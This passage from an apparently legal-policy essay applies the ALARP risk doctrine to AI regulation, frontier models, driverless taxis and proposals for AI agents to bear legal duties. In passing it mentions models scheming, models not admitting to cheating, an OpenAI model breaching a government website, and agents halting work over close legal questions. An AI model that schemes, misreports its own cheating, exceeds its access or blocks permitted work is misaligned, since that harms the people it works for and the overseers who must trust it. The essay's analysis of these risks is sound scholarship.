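The European Parliament proposed the wording "as far as technically feasible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred this to the Commission's phrase, but thought it would work only if people read it less literally, in light of the draft's references to reasonableness. They suggested ALARP as a compromise because it takes cost into account while favouring safety. They also noted that some practitioners allow greater disproportion as the risk rises, and thought this suited AI because some of its risks are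 unlikely but very serious.

The final Act adopted the Parliament's wording on technical feasibility, but not its proposal that the residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable. It limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it refers to an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. A court could rely on these passages to consider cost, but the article contains no test of gross disproportion.

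Suppose the warehouse's agent counted as a high-risk system and the sensor cost £40,000 a year, ten times the value of the injuries it would prevent. Under ALARP, the warehouse company may refuse the sensor, but on a literal reading of Article 9, the provider would have to design it into the system because this is technically feasible.

The result for the barrier is nearly the opposite, because ALARP requires the warehouse company to fit it, but a barrier beside a walkway is not part of the AI system's design. The provider might have to tell customers that they need one, but the employer's duty to install it would come mainly from workplace safety law. Article 9 may therefore be stricter about cost than ALARP, but it covers fewer measures.

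Article 9 also covers risks to fundamental rights, which are harder to weigh against cost. HSE publishes a money value for preventing a death, but no comparable figure exists for preventing an unfair rejection by a hiring system. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that such judgments are partly political, and that commercial developers have an incentive to resolve doubts in favour of lower costs. They want regulators and the people affected to help make these judgments.

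They are also wary of relying on whatever the industry's leaders do. They report that in 2023 Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted so that it could keep up with OpenAI. If good practice meant common practice, competition could lower the legal standard for everyone. HSE's approach gives some protection because the regulator decides which practices to recognize.

Article 9 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028.

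### Thresholds for frontier AI

Rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly rely on thresholds. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that developers set capability thresholds based on how much risk they decide is acceptable. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards. They advised developers to base decisions mainly on capabilities because risk estimates were still unreliable.

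Under this approach, a developer can stop once its safeguards are good enough for the model's capabilities. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company could judge its safeguards sufficient and decline to add another, even a cheap one, which ALARP would not allow.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It lets the developer decide how far to reduce the risk. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have come closer to a general duty by requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

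Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026. Frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and promptly report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the announcement followed several hacking incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model breached an Australian government website. An ALARP duty would go further than these requirements, since a developer whose model had passed its evaluation would still have to consider what else it could do to reduce the risk.

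*Clear, Compelling Arguments* illustrates how this might work with several examples, one of which is the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer first tries to remove the hazard by keeping dangerous information out of the training data. The paper says this cannot fully succeed because there is so much data. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds "deliberative alignment", which trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Finally, the risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the risk that training on human feedback can make a model too eager to agree with its users.

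ALARP would require more comparisons than the example contains. A developer that cannot remove every dangerous document may still be able to remove most of them, so it would have to compare the cost of partial filtering with the reduction in risk. The same applies to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the measured rate from over 10% to under 1%, and suggests that the developer might accept the residual risk. Under ALARP, it could do so only if the cost of further training, closer monitoring or a more limited release would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

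The paper criticizes many AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. It contrasts this with aerospace, where engineers rely on careful decisions throughout a design as well as on tests of the finished aircraft. Filtering data out before training may be cheap, while retraining a finished model without it could be very expensive. A developer that considered ALARP only at deployment could therefore call retraining grossly disproportionate, even though filtering had been reasonably practicable months earlier.

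Some of these safety cases are also limited to catastrophes, which one proposal defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The ALARP duty in the 1974 Act has no such threshold and applies to any material risk, even to a single worker.

### Is ALARP both too strict and too lax?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, and William Widen, a law professor, object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that ALARP can require both too much and too little of a new technology.

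Suppose a company's driverless taxis kill five more people a year than human drivers would over the same journeys, and its engineers cannot improve them. The company can still take the taxis off the road. Using HSE's value of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, this would prevent about £11.3 million of harm a year. If the company would lose £50 million in profit, the cost would be 4.4 times the benefit. The company would have to withdraw the taxis under a disproportion factor of 10, which HSE suggests for high risks to the public, but could keep them under a factor of 3.

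If the taxis earned £200 million a year, even a factor of 10 would let them keep operating. Koopman and Widen are right that weighing costs against benefits can leave a gap, which British practice closes with the limit on intolerable risk. For a new technology, somebody first has to set that limit. The Automated Vehicles Act does this for self-driving cars by comparing them with careful human drivers, and such a limit works well alongside a duty to keep reducing the risk.

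The complaint that ALARP is too strict applies to driverless taxis that are already safer than human drivers. If a company delayed them for a year to make them safer still, people would meanwhile die in crashes that the existing version could have prevented, so the delay could lead to more deaths than it avoided. It would be sensible to count those deaths against the delay, but a court might not, because the ALARP duty concerns the risks that a company creates through its own business.

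The company can often avoid this choice by launching where the taxis perform best and adding improvements as they become ready, which ALARP allows.

### Should AI agents have legal duties?

Some legal scholars want AI agents to have duties of their own. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. They focus mainly on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A government that wants to act unlawfully usually needs people to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse, but obedient AI agents would remove that obstacle.

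O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Modern models can read laws and reason about them in ordinary language, whereas older proposals required engineers to translate each law into computer code.

There are good reasons to consider placing duties on AI agents themselves. An agent may have information at the moment of action that no manager has. Many laws apply only to people, so an AI system's action may break no law even if the same action by a person would be a crime. Duties for AI agents would give developers a definite standard for training and testing, and might help where nobody in an organization is clearly at fault.

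Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from a similar problem but place the duty on the people and companies that design and use AI. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they observe that liability often depends on what someone intended. Current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so a company might escape liability by using a program where it would once have used an employee. Their main answer is to judge conduct by objective standards and require reasonable care from those who design and use AI, so that a company does not owe less care because it has replaced a human with an AI agent.

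ALARP already works much as Ayres and Balkin recommend, because a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone intended to expose people to a risk. An AI system's lack of intentions therefore gives little reason to move the ALARP duty to the system.

### Applying ALARP to an agent

If Parliament nevertheless made the warehouse agent a duty holder, it could either leave the agent without property or require somebody to give it funds of its own.

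| Question | Company | Agent without property | Agent with its own funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose sacrifice counts? | The company's | Unclear, since the agent has no money to lose | The agent's, using money that someone else supplied |
| Who can pay for a measure? | The company | The agent's owner | The agent, until its funds run out |
| What sanctions are available? | Fines, and prosecution of directors or managers | Retraining or shutdown | Loss of funds, retraining or shutdown |
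| Who gives reasons? | Managers and experts, using company records | The agent, though its account may be unreliable | The agent, with the same difficulty |

The barrier costs £5,000 a year, which an agent without property cannot pay. If only the agent's own sacrifice counted, no measure could be grossly disproportionate, because the agent would sacrifice nothing. It would then have to seek every possible reduction in risk, even by closing the warehouse. If the company's £5,000 counted instead, the agent would be weighing a sacrifice that only the company could make.

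The law could treat lost reward as the agent's sacrifice, but engineers choose how large the reward is. They could make the sacrifice for every safety measure look ten times as large by multiplying the profit part of the reward by ten. With a company, by contrast, an inspector can compare the claimed cost of a barrier with the supplier's invoice.

HSE also does not let a duty holder leave out a measure because it cannot afford it. An agent with no money could therefore have a duty to provide measures it could not provide. Parliament could avoid this by limiting the agent's duty to what it controls, as Australian law does when several people share a duty. The warehouse agent would then have to choose the right speed, which its training objective already rewards, and the company would still have to find and buy the barrier.

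Sanctioning an AI agent would also be difficult. A fine on an agent without property would fall on its owner. A court could order a shutdown, but the main effect would be to deprive the company of its vehicles' output. It is also unclear whom the court would be punishing, since the company might run 50 copies of the same policy or retrain it between the injury and the trial.

Defenders of AI duties can reply that companies are legal inventions too. A company has no body to imprison, but the law lets it own property, sign contracts and pay fines. Parliament could require an AI agent to have £1 million in funds or insurance, the authority to order equipment and a human representative in court. This agent could buy the barrier and compensate an injured worker, so a change in the law could remove the practical objections.

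The arrangement would still be easy to abuse. The drone company could assign its most dangerous flights to an agent with only £10,000, leaving the victims of a crash with almost nothing to claim. Companies sometimes use poorly funded subsidiaries in a similar way. Parliament would have to set minimum funds for agents, and would probably also keep the drone company liable. If it did, the agent would be an additional duty holder, and the company would owe everything it owes now.

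AI agents do best on the last question in the table. A language model could explain in more detail than a busy manager why it rejected a measure, and it could answer a court's questions about the figures. Its account might not describe how it reached the decision, and AISI found that most of the models it tested did not admit to cheating. But people also invent reasons afterwards, and the signatures on the Nimrod safety case show that human approval can mean just as little. The need to give reasons is therefore a weaker argument against AI duty holders than the problems of money and control.

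### Respecting the law without replacing the duty holder

An organization that trains an agent to respect the law still owes the ALARP duty itself. Suppose a manager tells the warehouse company's AI assistant to delete the £8,000 quotation for the sensor so that the company can claim it never saw the offer. A law-following agent would refuse. The vehicle controller could likewise refuse to run at full speed if someone had removed the barrier to save space. Either refusal would make it harder for the company to breach its duty.

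Refusal works less well when the law is uncertain. If a measure costs 2.9 times its benefit, a small change in the injury estimates could determine whether the company must adopt it. An agent may not know that the company has ordered something better, or that the measure would create another hazard. If it stopped work over every close case, managers would soon look for a way to disable its refusals. The agent would usually do better to choose the safer of its available actions, report its doubt and let the company decide what to buy.

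A law-following agent can also fail. The vehicle controller might not recognize that the barrier was missing, or might accept a false assurance that the company had replaced it with something safer. The company would then have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable, including training the agent, testing how reliably it refused, and limiting the speed by other means.

Replacing the duty holder would have the opposite effect. Suppose the law allowed the drone company to name its agent as the sole duty holder for flights over the town. If the agent overlooked the river route, the company would have committed no breach, even though it chose the agent, earned the profits and could have paid for the safer route. The company would also have a reason to keep the agent's list of routes short, since it would no longer have to justify the ones left out.
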